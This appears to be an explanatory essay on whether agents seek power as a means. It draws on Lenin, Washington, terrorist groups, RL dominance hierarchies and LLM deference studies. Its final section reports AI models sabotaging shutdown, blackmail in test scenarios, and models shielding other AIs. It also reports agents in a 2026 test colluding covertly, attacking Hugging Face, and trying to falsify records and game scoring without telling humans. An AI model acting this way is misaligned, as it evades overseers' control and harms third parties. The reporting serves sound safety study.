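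The business owner and the robot also differ in what would satisfy them. Lammers and colleagues found that people wanted power less once they had gained autonomy. The robot would stop seeking protection once the remaining risk of interruption was too small to be worth reducing. Its designers could also remove the motive by giving it a goal that an interruption does not frustrate, such as Boudry's conditional goals. The same approach would not work on the business owner, who might be just as angry if the officials paid her in full for every hour they took from her.

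## Power wanted for a cause

Some people seek power to carry out an ideology. For example, a revolutionary who wants to abolish private property may conclude that he has to control the government first. If that goal really is why he wants power, he is the closest human parallel to an AI system that seeks power as a means to some other goal.

The sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that politicians seek power either as a means to other aims, idealistic or selfish, or for its own sake, to enjoy the "prestige-feeling" it gives. The second description, like Bertrand Russell's "personal success", could mean wanting either control or admiration.

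Weber thought a politician could serve a cause and still enjoy power. He believed that even people in modest political posts enjoy influencing others, and that a "power instinct" is normal in a politician because he cannot avoid using power as a means. In Weber's view, a politician goes wrong when he seeks power for "purely personal self-intoxication" instead of for the cause. Weber blamed this mainly on vanity, which also tempts politicians to prefer the appearance of power to real power.

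A leader's own motives may not determine what he achieves, either. Anyone who wants to establish justice by force needs followers and has to reward them. Weber thought that most followers want revenge, adventure, spoils or power, and that even a sincere belief in the cause often serves to justify these desires. He had the Bolsheviks in mind, among others.

### The Bolsheviks and the Constituent Assembly

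Before they took power, Vladimir Lenin's Bolsheviks, a Russian Marxist party, campaigned for a Constituent Assembly, an elected body to write a constitution. Tony Cliff, a writer sympathetic to Lenin, notes that between April and October 1917 Lenin repeatedly promised that only the Bolsheviks would call the Assembly without delay.

The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in October and let the elections go ahead in November. About 42 million people voted. According to Siegelbaum, in *Constituent Assembly*, the various factions of the Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), a party with strong peasant support, won about half the vote and the Bolsheviks 24%. In December, Lenin gave his reasons for not accepting the result in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* (1917):

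- The SRs had submitted joint lists of candidates and then split, so voters could not choose between the Left SRs, who supported the October revolution, and the Right SRs, who opposed it.
- Most people had voted before they could know what the revolution meant.
- The soviets, which were councils of workers', soldiers' and peasants' deputies, were a higher form of democracy than the Assembly and offered the least painful route to socialism.
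- Civil war had begun, and the interests of the revolution mattered more than the Assembly's formal rights.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive. The Bolsheviks won 24% of the vote, and they and the Left SRs would have had a majority together if slightly more than half of SR voters had preferred the left faction. A new election with separate lists could have shown whether they did, and Lenin did propose new elections. But he also demanded that the Assembly recognise Soviet power unreservedly, so a second defeat would not have removed the Bolsheviks from government.

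The Assembly met on 5 January 1918, by the calendar Russia then used. It elected a Right SR as its president and passed a land law before soldiers and Red Guards told the delegates to leave. The next day, Red Guards kept them out. In his draft of the decree dissolving the Assembly, Lenin (1918) wrote that it had refused to recognise Soviet power and could only serve as a screen for people trying to overthrow that power. He added that giving up the soviets' power for the sake of the Assembly would make the revolution collapse.

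Some leading Bolsheviks disagreed about what the revolution required. In the historian Alexander Rabinowitch's account, which Smith discusses in *Year One in Petrograd*, the party's moderates wanted a government of all the socialist parties and feared that ruling alone would lead to "political terror". Rabinowitch blames Lenin's refusal to compromise for the failure of talks on such a government. Smith doubts that goodwill would have been enough, because the Mensheviks (a rival Marxist party) and the Right Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) thought Russia was not yet ready for a socialist revolution. The Bolsheviks did form a coalition with the Left SRs, who accepted Soviet power.

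### The ban on factions

By March 1921 the Bolsheviks, now called the Communist Party, had defeated the main armies fighting them in the civil war. But, as Schapiro notes in *Lenin and the Russian Revolution*, peasants and workers were resisting Communist rule, and ordinary party members were attacking the leadership. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had rebelled in the name of the soviets.

At the party's Tenth Congress that month, Lenin proposed a ban on organised groups within the party. He argued in *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P* that factions gave the revolution's enemies divisions to exploit, whatever their members intended. The resolution the congress adopted, *On Party Unity* (1921), dissolved every group with its own platform and threatened immediate expulsion for anyone who disobeyed. Lenin asked the congress not to publish one clause, which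 allowed a special meeting of senior officials to expel members of the Central Committee, the party's leading body, by a two-thirds vote.

Lenin left some room for challenge. When a delegate proposed banning elections to future congresses on the basis of rival platforms, Lenin objected that one congress could not bind the next and that members had to be able to appeal to the whole party over fundamental disagreements. He also supported electing members of the dissolved Workers' Opposition group to the Central Committee. These concessions are some evidence against the idea that he wanted only personal rule, though he risked little by making them while he had a majority.

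### Cause or personal rule

Historians disagree about what Lenin wanted. Martin Malia described the extremes in a 2001 article in The New York Review of Books. Neil Harding sees a Marxist who consistently based his decisions on ideology, while Richard Pipes, on Malia's account, sees a cynic who used ideology to hide a pursuit of power for its own sake. Robert Service, in the biography Malia was reviewing, reconstructs Lenin's motives one decision at a time. Malia concluded that Lenin wanted "power for a purpose". Malia may have oversimplified Pipes's view. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his *Russia Under the Bolshevik Regime*, Pipes considered the Bolsheviks fanatics who seized Russia as a springboard for world revolution.

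Bertrand Russell's test requires decisions in which holding power conflicted with pursuing the goal. Such decisions are hard to find:

| What Lenin's government did | If he wanted power for the revolution | If he wanted power itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolved the Assembly in 1918 | The majority rejected Soviet rule | The majority could have replaced him |
| Accepted a costly peace with Germany in 1918 | The revolution had to survive before it could spread | Peace helped him stay in office |
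| Nationalised industry and trade between 1918 and 1921 | Communism required it | It gave his government control of the economy |
| Invaded Poland in 1920 | Victory could spread the revolution | Victory would extend his influence, but defeat could weaken him |
| Allowed some private trade in 1921 | Revolts and famine threatened the revolution | Revolts and famine threatened his office |

The best evidence for Malia's reading is that Lenin took risks for the revolution that a man who wanted only to stay in office might have avoided. Malia attributes the economic policies of the civil war to ideological fanaticism. Workers and peasants revolted against these policies, which Lenin abandoned reluctantly. But seizing grain also fed the cities his government depended on, and he may not have foreseen how strongly people would resist.

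Lenin probably wanted power largely for the revolution, but he still would not give it up after losing an election. An AI system with a goal that most people rejected might likewise treat their opposition as a reason to keep control.

Power gathered for a cause can also pass to someone with different motives. In a passage Malia quotes, Service lists the one-party state, the political police and the ban on dissent within the party among the things Stalin inherited from Lenin.

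### Washington's resignation

George Washington gave up power when his aim seemed secure. He commanded the American army in the War of Independence and resigned in December 1783, three months after Britain signed a treaty recognising the United States. By 1787 he feared that the union was failing, and he returned to public life to preside over the convention that wrote the Constitution. He then served two terms as president and declined to seek a third.

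Someone who wanted power only as a means would behave much the same way, leaving office when the goal was safe and returning if it was in danger. But Washington cared a great deal about his reputation, and resigning made him more admired than ever. His resignation is therefore evidence against a strong desire for control, but not against a desire for status.

Lenin did not necessarily love power more than Washington did. A treaty could secure Washington's goal of independence, but Lenin's goal was more distant. He told the 1921 congress that Russia would need at least ten years to build up large-scale industry, and that classes would survive for many years. A leader with such a distant goal may never reach the point where he is willing to give up power. Washington could also leave independence to politicians who wanted it as much as he did, while most of the Assembly opposed Lenin's programme.

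### What members of violent groups want

People who join a political movement may not want power or even care much about the cause. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) argued that terrorists act mainly to form close bonds with fellow members. He accepted the common assumption that terrorists are rational, but disputed that they pursue political ends, because their behaviour did not fit those ends.

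In *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, Schneier summarises evidence that terrorist groups often attack anonymously, which leaves the target government with no one to make concessions to. They change their political aims, sometimes radically, and attack other groups with the same aims. They also resist disbanding, even after achieving their stated aims or failing for years. Many members had no earlier involvement in the cause, and Abrahms compares their reasons for joining to those of young people who join street gangs.

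In their reply, *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth and colleagues (2009) welcomed Abrahms's challenge but argued that he had rejected the strategic explanation without enough evidence. They thought it could account for the puzzling behaviour once one considers what happens inside the groups. For example, leaders might attack a rival group with the same aims to win over its supporters, which could make their own group more effective later.

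Refusing to disband is also ambiguous. Middle East Quarterly (2010) cites the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's finding that most terrorist groups choose not to negotiate, because their survival comes to matter more to them than their stated cause. This resembles Mill's account of the miser. But a group might also stay together because it does not trust the government to keep an agreement.

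Abrahms and his critics could both be partly right if leaders and members tend to have different motives. A leader might pursue a political aim with the help of people who joined mainly for companionship. The group's behaviour would then be poor evidence of what a single agent with that aim would do.

### Ngo on the AI safety movement

People who try to prevent AI disasters may also seek power for the sake of a goal. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, called their movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI for jobs and grants. He said that this tendency did not make the movement's members selfish or their strategies wrong.

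Ngo thought the movement sought power more than most advocacy groups do, for three reasons. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, which makes power an obvious means. They feel that the threat of disaster is urgent and that others will act too late. They also focus on recruiting elites with similar motives. The first two reasons are close to the useful-means view, since they explain the pursuit of power by how people reason about their goal.

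In Ngo's view, outsiders resist a group's attempts to gain power whatever the reason, because they cannot easily check its motives. He recommended informing the public and creating safeguards against concentrated power. He also warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome, because people who believe this will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan. If they meet resistance, they may become more worried and try to exert even more control.

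Some readers doubted that Ngo had real evidence for his comparison with other advocacy groups, and one pointed out that his own employer was seeking far more power than the people he was describing. Another argued that asking a government to restrict AI gives the person asking hardly any power, which is a good objection to treating every such campaign as a bid for power. Ngo replied that outsiders would be suspicious either way. A later reviewer, writing beneath the post, accepted his facts but thought he had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue.

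Ngo, who now works independently, has since argued that companies trying to build human-level AI "captured" AI safety. If he is right, a movement that sought influence over these companies ended up serving their interests. Weber expected political action to produce results like this, far from its original purpose.

### How far the comparison holds

Ideologues give some support to the useful-means view, but their devotion to a cause is hard to separate from their other motives. A politician can present a desire for admiration as devotion to a cause, and may believe it himself. Ideologues also have the same evolved drives as everyone else. Malia traces Lenin's mission to the injury done to his family rather than to compassion for the people. Polite society had shunned the family after the government executed his brother. An AI system might have no equivalent of this resentment. If it could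 run many copies of itself, it might also have less need for followers with their own motives.

The comparison does not fail just because a cause has human origins. A man may want revolution out of anger and still want power only because the revolution requires it. His anger weakens the comparison if it also makes him enjoy ruling his enemies, or makes him seize power that he would have shared if he had reasoned calmly. Wanting socialism was not enough to make a person insist on ruling alone, since the Bolshevik moderates wanted it too and did not insist on this.

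Famous leaders are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 1,000 revolutionaries are equally devoted to a cause, and 100 of them also love power. If 10% of the power-lovers and 1% of the others end up leading a government, 10 leaders will love power and 9 will not. A historian who studied only the leaders would find that most loved power, although nine in ten revolutionaries did not. The historian would also overestimate how often devotion to a cause leads people to seek high office, because the sample would leave out everyone who never tried.

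A clean case of wanting power for a cause would involve people who cared little for power or admiration before they took up the cause. Their goal would have a definite end, and power would clearly help them reach it. Nobody would know who held the power. Researchers would follow the people who turned power down or failed to get it, as well as those who got it.

An experiment could come close to showing whether people want power only as a means to help a cause. Researchers could first use the method of Gomez-Martinez and Herz to find people who would not pay to decide what strangers earn. These participants would each choose a charity and could then pay, anonymously, to control how a group spends its money. Control would let them increase the donation to their charity in only half the groups. If participants paid for control only when it helped the charity, they would probably want it as a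 means. The researchers could then offer to transfer a participant's control, at no cost, to someone else who supported the same charity. A participant who cared only about the donation would accept.

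## Rank orders among learning agents that have no drive for rank

A programmer can build an agent with no desire for rank, though people without that desire are hard to find. If such agents still form a rank order, then a rank order alone does not show that its members have a drive for rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using simple programs that learned only from their scores in a game.

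### Six agents playing Chicken

The game was Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It closely resembles the Hawk-Dove game that biologists use to explain why animals give way. Two players each choose hawk or dove at the same time. The table shows what a player scores.

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
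| Player plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Player plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

In each round, a program randomly paired the six agents in a group, and each pair played once. An agent saw only its opponent's ID number. It had no record of earlier rounds, so two agents could not take turns. Each agent had its own neural network, which a standard learning algorithm adjusted after every 512 rounds to raise that agent's score. No agent was stronger than another, and none received a reward for rank.

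The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if, in their meetings, it played hawk more often by over 55 percentage points.

### Why it pays to give way

Suppose first that the agents cannot recognise each other and all play hawk with the same probability, p. Playing hawk then brings an average of −10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 15p, and playing dove brings −2p. If one choice paid better, the agents would learn to make it more often, so they can settle only where the two are equal:

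5 − 15p = −2p, so p = 5/13, or about 38%

Each agent then averages −2 × 5/13, or about −0.77 per round. Both agents in a pair play hawk about 15% of the time, and the losses from these clashes offset everything the hawks win from doves.

Agents that recognise each other can avoid the clashes. If A always plays hawk against B and B always plays dove, A gets 5 and B loses 2, for an average of 1.5. Neither can do better by changing its move alone, since A would get 0 by playing dove and B would lose 10 by playing hawk.

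Small accidents can start such an arrangement. Suppose A happens to play hawk against B half the time. B then averages −2.5 from hawk and −1 from dove, so it learns to play dove more. Once B plays hawk only 20% of the time, A averages 2 from hawk and −0.4 from dove, so A learns to play hawk more, which gives B even more reason to yield.

In a complete rank order, an agent's average score depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

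| Opponents it dominates | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2 |

Every agent except the lowest does better than the −0.77 it would average without recognition. The lowest does worse, but it would not gain by rebelling, because it would lose 10 instead of 2 if it played hawk against any of the others.

Agents can settle into different roles without recognizing one another. Two of the six could always play hawk while the other four always play dove, and none could gain by changing alone. But the two hawks would clash whenever they met, and the group would average only about 0.13.

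### What the groups learned

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents, and the agents in each group settled into stable relationships. The groups produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three groups. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

Cycles would have been far more common if each pair had settled its relationship independently. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allows 32,768 possible hierarchies, and only 720 have no cycles. A likely reason cycles were rare is that each agent used one network against all its opponents. An agent that learned early that playing hawk worked against one opponent would then be more inclined to try it against the rest.

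Chance seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. If each hierarchy with a cycle came from a single group, the other 283 groups produced 231 different orders. Picking 283 times at random from the 720 possible orders would give about 234 different orders.

To test whether recognition mattered, the researchers sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. The more often they did this, the less the two agents in a pair differed in how often they played hawk. This is good evidence that the agents' rank orders depended on recognizing their opponents.

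The orders could also persist after most of the agents that formed them were replaced. The researchers took some trained agents from a group, filled the remaining places with untrained ones, and trained the newcomers. They then checked whether each pair of newcomers ranked in the same order as the two agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

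The two experienced agents could pass on relationships in which they took no part because they still played hawk against the numbers they had dominated. A newcomer in a low position therefore soon learned to yield, while one in a high position found that playing hawk was rewarded. Each would tend to carry this habit into its meetings with other newcomers. If the order between two newcomers always matched the old one when an experienced agent ranked between them, and otherwise had even odds of matching, the median match would be five pairs out of six, or 83%.

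Each dominant agent played hawk because doing so had brought it rewards. This was enough to punish any newcomer that failed to yield, even though no agent was trying to teach the newcomers or preserve the old rank order.

### Hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four hens that other researchers had watched for two days. Hens and agents both tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. Rachum and colleagues also compared 30 groups of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. Among both agents and mice, the highest- and lowest-ranked individuals were the least likely to belong to a cycle.

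The comparison with mice is weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy have the same cause, because the researchers chose the agents' learning speed to make them as similar to the mice as possible. A few random upsets in any rank order would also produce the pattern. If the third-ranked animal loses to the sixth, the resulting cycle includes every animal ranked between them, so animals in the middle end up in cycles more often than those at the ends.

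### Whether the agents were seeking rank

The agents ended up with ranks that they had not sought even as a means to something else. The learning algorithm treated each round as a complete game, so it credited a choice only with that round's score, not with any effect on how the opponent would play later. An agent could learn that playing hawk against B scored well, but not that clashing with B now would make B yield in future.

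An agent that could foresee this would have an instrumental reason to fight for rank. In each clash it gets 8 less than it would by yielding. If its opponent gives in after three clashes, the agent is 24 behind, but it then gets 7 more in each later meeting than if it had yielded, so it is ahead after four of them. Rachum and colleagues suggest trying algorithms that take other agents' learning into account, which they expect might lead agents to pursue high rank.

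The experiment therefore weakens any argument that infers a drive for rank from hierarchies in people or animals. It gives less support to the useful-means view, because these agents had only one goal, a high score, and the only way to get it was to play hawk against an opponent that yielded. A stronger test would be to give the agents some other task, such as fetching coffee through a narrow door, and see whether they still formed a rank order.

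### Fixed rules and evolved rewards

Two older kinds of simulation produce rank orders by other means. One is DomWorld, a model of primate groups in which the agents have no score to improve. Hemelrijk (2000), in *Towards the integration of social dominance and spatial structure*, aimed to show how such models could help explain the way dominance and an animal's position in space affect each other.

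DomWorld's agents follow fixed rules. They move closer when others are far away. When another agent comes too close, an agent attacks if it estimates that it would win. The winner chases and the loser flees. As *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* explains, each agent has a dominance value, and its chance of winning is its own value divided by the sum of both agents' values. If two agents start at 10, each has a 50% chance. If the first fight moves 2 points from the loser to the winner, the winner's chance in the next fight is 12/20, or 60%. Early luck can grow into a lasting difference in rank.

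DomWorld shows that a rank order can have simple causes. But its designers programmed agents to attack when they expect to win, so it can't show whether agents would learn to do this. It also leaves out coalitions and family ties, as *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* acknowledges, and coalitions are the main check on human bullies.

*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extends a model that the zoologist Olof Leimar published in 2021, which combines learning with simulated evolution. Eight animals of differing strength meet in pairs over a season and learn whether to be aggressive or submissive towards each opponent. The survivors reproduce at the end of the season, and those with higher rank have more offspring. The offspring inherit features of their parents' learning, such as its speed and how far a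 win or loss against one opponent affects behaviour towards others.

Animals also inherit how rewarding aggression feels. Offspring arrive too late in the season for an animal to learn from them, so it learns from this immediate reward and from the penalty of fighting. The reward is the closest thing in any of these models to an evolved drive for dominance.

The simulated animals formed stable hierarchies, and most pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. Stronger animals usually ranked higher, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions of the simulation. When most reproduction did not depend on rank and the rest went to the top animal alone, low-ranking animals had less to gain from fighting and gave up sooner, even though they had inherited a liking for aggression.

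*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why evolution might distort what a learner finds rewarding. In one of its examples, five players repeatedly choose between two options, and each scores a point for every other player who chose differently. If everyone chooses at random, each averages 2 points. If one player always picks the second option while the others learn from their scores, the others end up picking it only a third of the time. This adaptation raises the stubborn player's average to about 2.67 points, while the others still average 2.

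In Chicken, likewise, an agent with a built-in liking for hawk could teach ordinary learners to yield and so score close to 5 per round, compared with an average of 1.5. If developers kept the highest-scoring agents and copied them, they would unknowingly select for this liking, consistent with the trained-drive view. The advantage would shrink as such agents became common, because they would meet each other more often and lose 10. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work in which selection led learners to overvalue the rewards of the less cooperative action.

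### Language models and rank

Language models are trained on human writing about bosses and subordinates, so they may defer without having learned to from any contest. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of the same OpenAI model rate the sentiment of film reviews. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. When one copy was labelled "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%.

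Labels mattered less when the two models differed in ability. An older, weaker model, whatever its label, deferred to a stronger one in 78% of trials. Calling the stronger model senior reduced its deference to 37%. Calling the weaker model senior did not reduce its deference, and both models then deferred about 75% of the time.

Deference can also make agents less safe. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a 2026 study that gave pairs of language models roles such as manager and employee. The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests. In both studies the researchers assigned the ranks, so the results show that agents will defer to a higher rank but not that they try to gain one.

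*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 18 language-model agents with no assigned ranks, 12 of them in two family clans. Over 30 rounds, the agents discussed how to divide up work and then each chose what to produce. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority, while talking more or having done well so far made no reliable difference.

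This is closer to setting the agenda than to dominance, because no agent could threaten another. Part of the link may also be automatic, since others can't adopt proposals from an agent that makes none. The agents also had some idea of rank, because Ji and colleagues had designed them to judge how far others' behaviour conferred status or asserted power.

### The conditions the designers supplied

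Rachum and colleagues gave their agents no desire for rank, but they did give them a game in which a rank order pays. Changing the game shows how much depends on each of its features:

| Feature of the game | What would happen without it |
|---|---|
| A hawk gains from a dove | If it gained nothing, no agent would have a reason to play hawk |
| A clash is worse than yielding | If a clash cost 1 instead of 10, hawk would always be the better choice and nobody would yield |
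| The agents recognise each other | They could not yield to some opponents and stand firm against others |
| The agents have to meet | If staying away scored 0, the lowest agent would leave, and so would each new lowest agent after it |

Biological models and observations support the second row. When Leimar and Bshary removed all the disadvantages of fighting, the animals in their model never stopped fighting and no hierarchy formed. Fighting can also continue because yielding would mean losing too much. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony.

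The last row matters because people can often leave. Hunter-gatherers escape a bully by joining another band, but the lowest agent in Chicken cannot leave and keeps losing 2. *Avoiding the bullies* describes a simulation in which agents learn how to play and can also avoid each other by learning whom to visit.

Groups of language-model agents already work in finance, defence, energy, social media and personal assistance, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Few of these uses clearly meet all the conditions. Hashemi and Macy's *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* describes 32,000 agents that interacted over a year on Chirper.ai, a social media platform for AI agents. These agents could meet repeatedly and might compete for attention, but an agent loses little by ignoring a rival's posts. Trading programs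 compete for the same bargains, but on an anonymous exchange they would not know which rivals they faced. Two personal assistants trying to book the last table at a restaurant may never meet again.

Pricing programs at two petrol stations on the same road would come closer. They compete for the same customers every day, can identify each other and can't leave. A price war would hurt both stations, and a program that learned from its profits might learn that its rival always backed down. Agents that share a limited supply of computing time could be in a similar position if each could hold on to processors that another needed and both jobs would fail if neither gave way. Many language models stop learning once they are in use, but an agent that keeps notes could still record which others tend to yield.

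Rachum and colleagues would welcome some of these hierarchies because they expect such hierarchies to help artificial agents coordinate. A rank order does raise the average score in Chicken from −0.77 to 1.5, but a coin toss before each meeting could do the same. If the coin decides which agent plays hawk, neither agent can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, and all six average 1.5. The operator would do best to introduce the coin before the agents have learned a rank order, because the top three agents in a rank order average more than 1.5. They would score lower by following the coin as long as the others keep yielding to them.

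## What current AI agents do when more control would help them

The agents that played Chicken could gain only points. Companies now give language-model agents long tasks and tools for writing code and using the internet, so an agent can sometimes do better by getting access it is not supposed to have, or by staying on when someone wants to switch it off. Agents have done both. Such an agent may be seeking control to finish its task, or for its own sake. It may also have misunderstood its instructions, or be imitating behaviour from the human writing it learned from.

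### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, and sometimes did so even when Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda in July 2025, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. To accept the shutdown, the model had to ask for the next problem straight away, which meant never handing in its answers. The team ran several versions 1,000 times each:

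| What the team told the model | Share of runs in which it accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

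The first two figures overstate how often Gemini resisted, because the team counted any action except complying as a failure, whether Gemini tried to disable the shutdown or only tried to hand in the answers early.

The last row is the best evidence about the motive. A drive to keep running would give a model as much reason to resist shutdown after handing in its answers as before, while a goal limited to the maths would give it no reason to resist afterwards, as LeCun said of a robot that has delivered its coffee. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate in this setting is probably below 0.3%.

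The model's written reasoning also supports the instrumental explanation. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least keep its progress. Confusion also contributed, since in 89% of those runs it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One researcher compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Players might well assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

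OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when the instructions gave shutdown priority. Palisade's own clarified instructions had reduced resistance but not ended it, and in Google DeepMind's tests they worked less well than Google DeepMind's instructions. A member of the Palisade team later agreed with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general desire to survive.

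None of this is evidence against the useful-means view, which predicts that a model will resist shutdown when shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. A reader commenting on the post made this point, suggesting that the models recognize that staying on is useful but give more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that a model might protect itself only to finish its current task, or because training had made it protect itself whatever the task, and that the experiment was evidence only of the first. The reader thought the distinction made little difference to the danger, because a model that concluded in every task that staying on was useful would behave much like one with a lasting desire to stay on.

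If an agent's reason for resisting shutdown comes from its instructions, whoever writes them can try to prevent the resistance by adding that shutdown comes first. But that addition, like the penalty for touching the coffee robot's switch, covers only the situations its writer thought of, and the researchers did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Another reader proposed a harder test, in which the goal that conflicts with shutdown comes from training instead of from the instructions. One of the researchers expected more resistance in that case.

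### Blackmail and imitation

The blackmail scenario that Boudry read as role-play comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). According to Anthropic's later summary, leading models in that study took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. A reader of the shutdown post pointed out that some models seemed to resist shutdown even when nobody had given them a specific goal. If so, trying to finish a task cannot fully explain their resistance.

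Anthropic now thinks the models were imitating what they had read. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic also says its newer models no longer behave this way. This agrees with Boudry's reading, but a company can train a behaviour away without knowing its cause. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with such stories and one without, and put both through the scenario.

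Good behaviour in these scenarios can also be misleading. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so the company did not trust its results to show what it would do in a real emergency.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers had found models also acting to prevent the shutdown of another AI system. A desire for their own survival would not explain this. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned from human writing to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

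### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Three investigators, two of them from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype the company never intended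 to release.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be broken into through the specified weakness, according to METR. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes without breaking in, but they believed that a program would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the scoring worked and to falsify their records. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scoring there. OpenAI was not using such a program, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they already had.

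METR had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details more generally | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
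| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30.

Several agents also behaved as we would expect if they wanted control only as a means to other goals. The one that set up the main message board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task because the newcomer had more computing budget left. The newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments, but it seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up no link to the software it needed to replace. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. Another agent abandoned an experiment that might have helped the others, after estimating that it would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own result.

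Fortune (2026) reported in August that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. Agents that could finish honestly seem to have had little use for the board, although they may have finished before they could find it.

The agents did not put their own survival first, either. Some took risks to get information for the others, and those risks ended their own runs. One still had a very large budget, but it thought the scoring program would reject it because it had seen its hidden code too early. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had a reason to refuse the sacrifice.

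Such sacrifices did nothing for the agent's own task, so the goal of passing the test cannot explain them either. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and this training may have led them to collaborate in a group that nobody had authorised. They often treated the group's aims as their own, and together they gained far more access than one agent could have.

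The 66 agents that wanted equipment or login details in general are the most likely to have wanted control more broadly. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. Bostrom's thesis could explain this, since access has so many uses that an agent might collect it before needing it. But training might also have rewarded getting access so often that the agents sought it out of habit, or came to want it for itself. Researchers could give the same agents tasks they could finish honestly, keep the same access available, and see whether they still took it. METR could not run such a test on the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated it.

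The agents misunderstood the scoring but not what they were allowed to do. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often acknowledged that their actions were out of bounds, but none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, so LeCun was wrong to say that they were doing exactly what people had asked them to do.

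A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. No agent alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell, though they did not look for a way to report. Models took forbidden shortcuts much less often when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave them an approved way to report an obstacle, so a similar option might have helped here.

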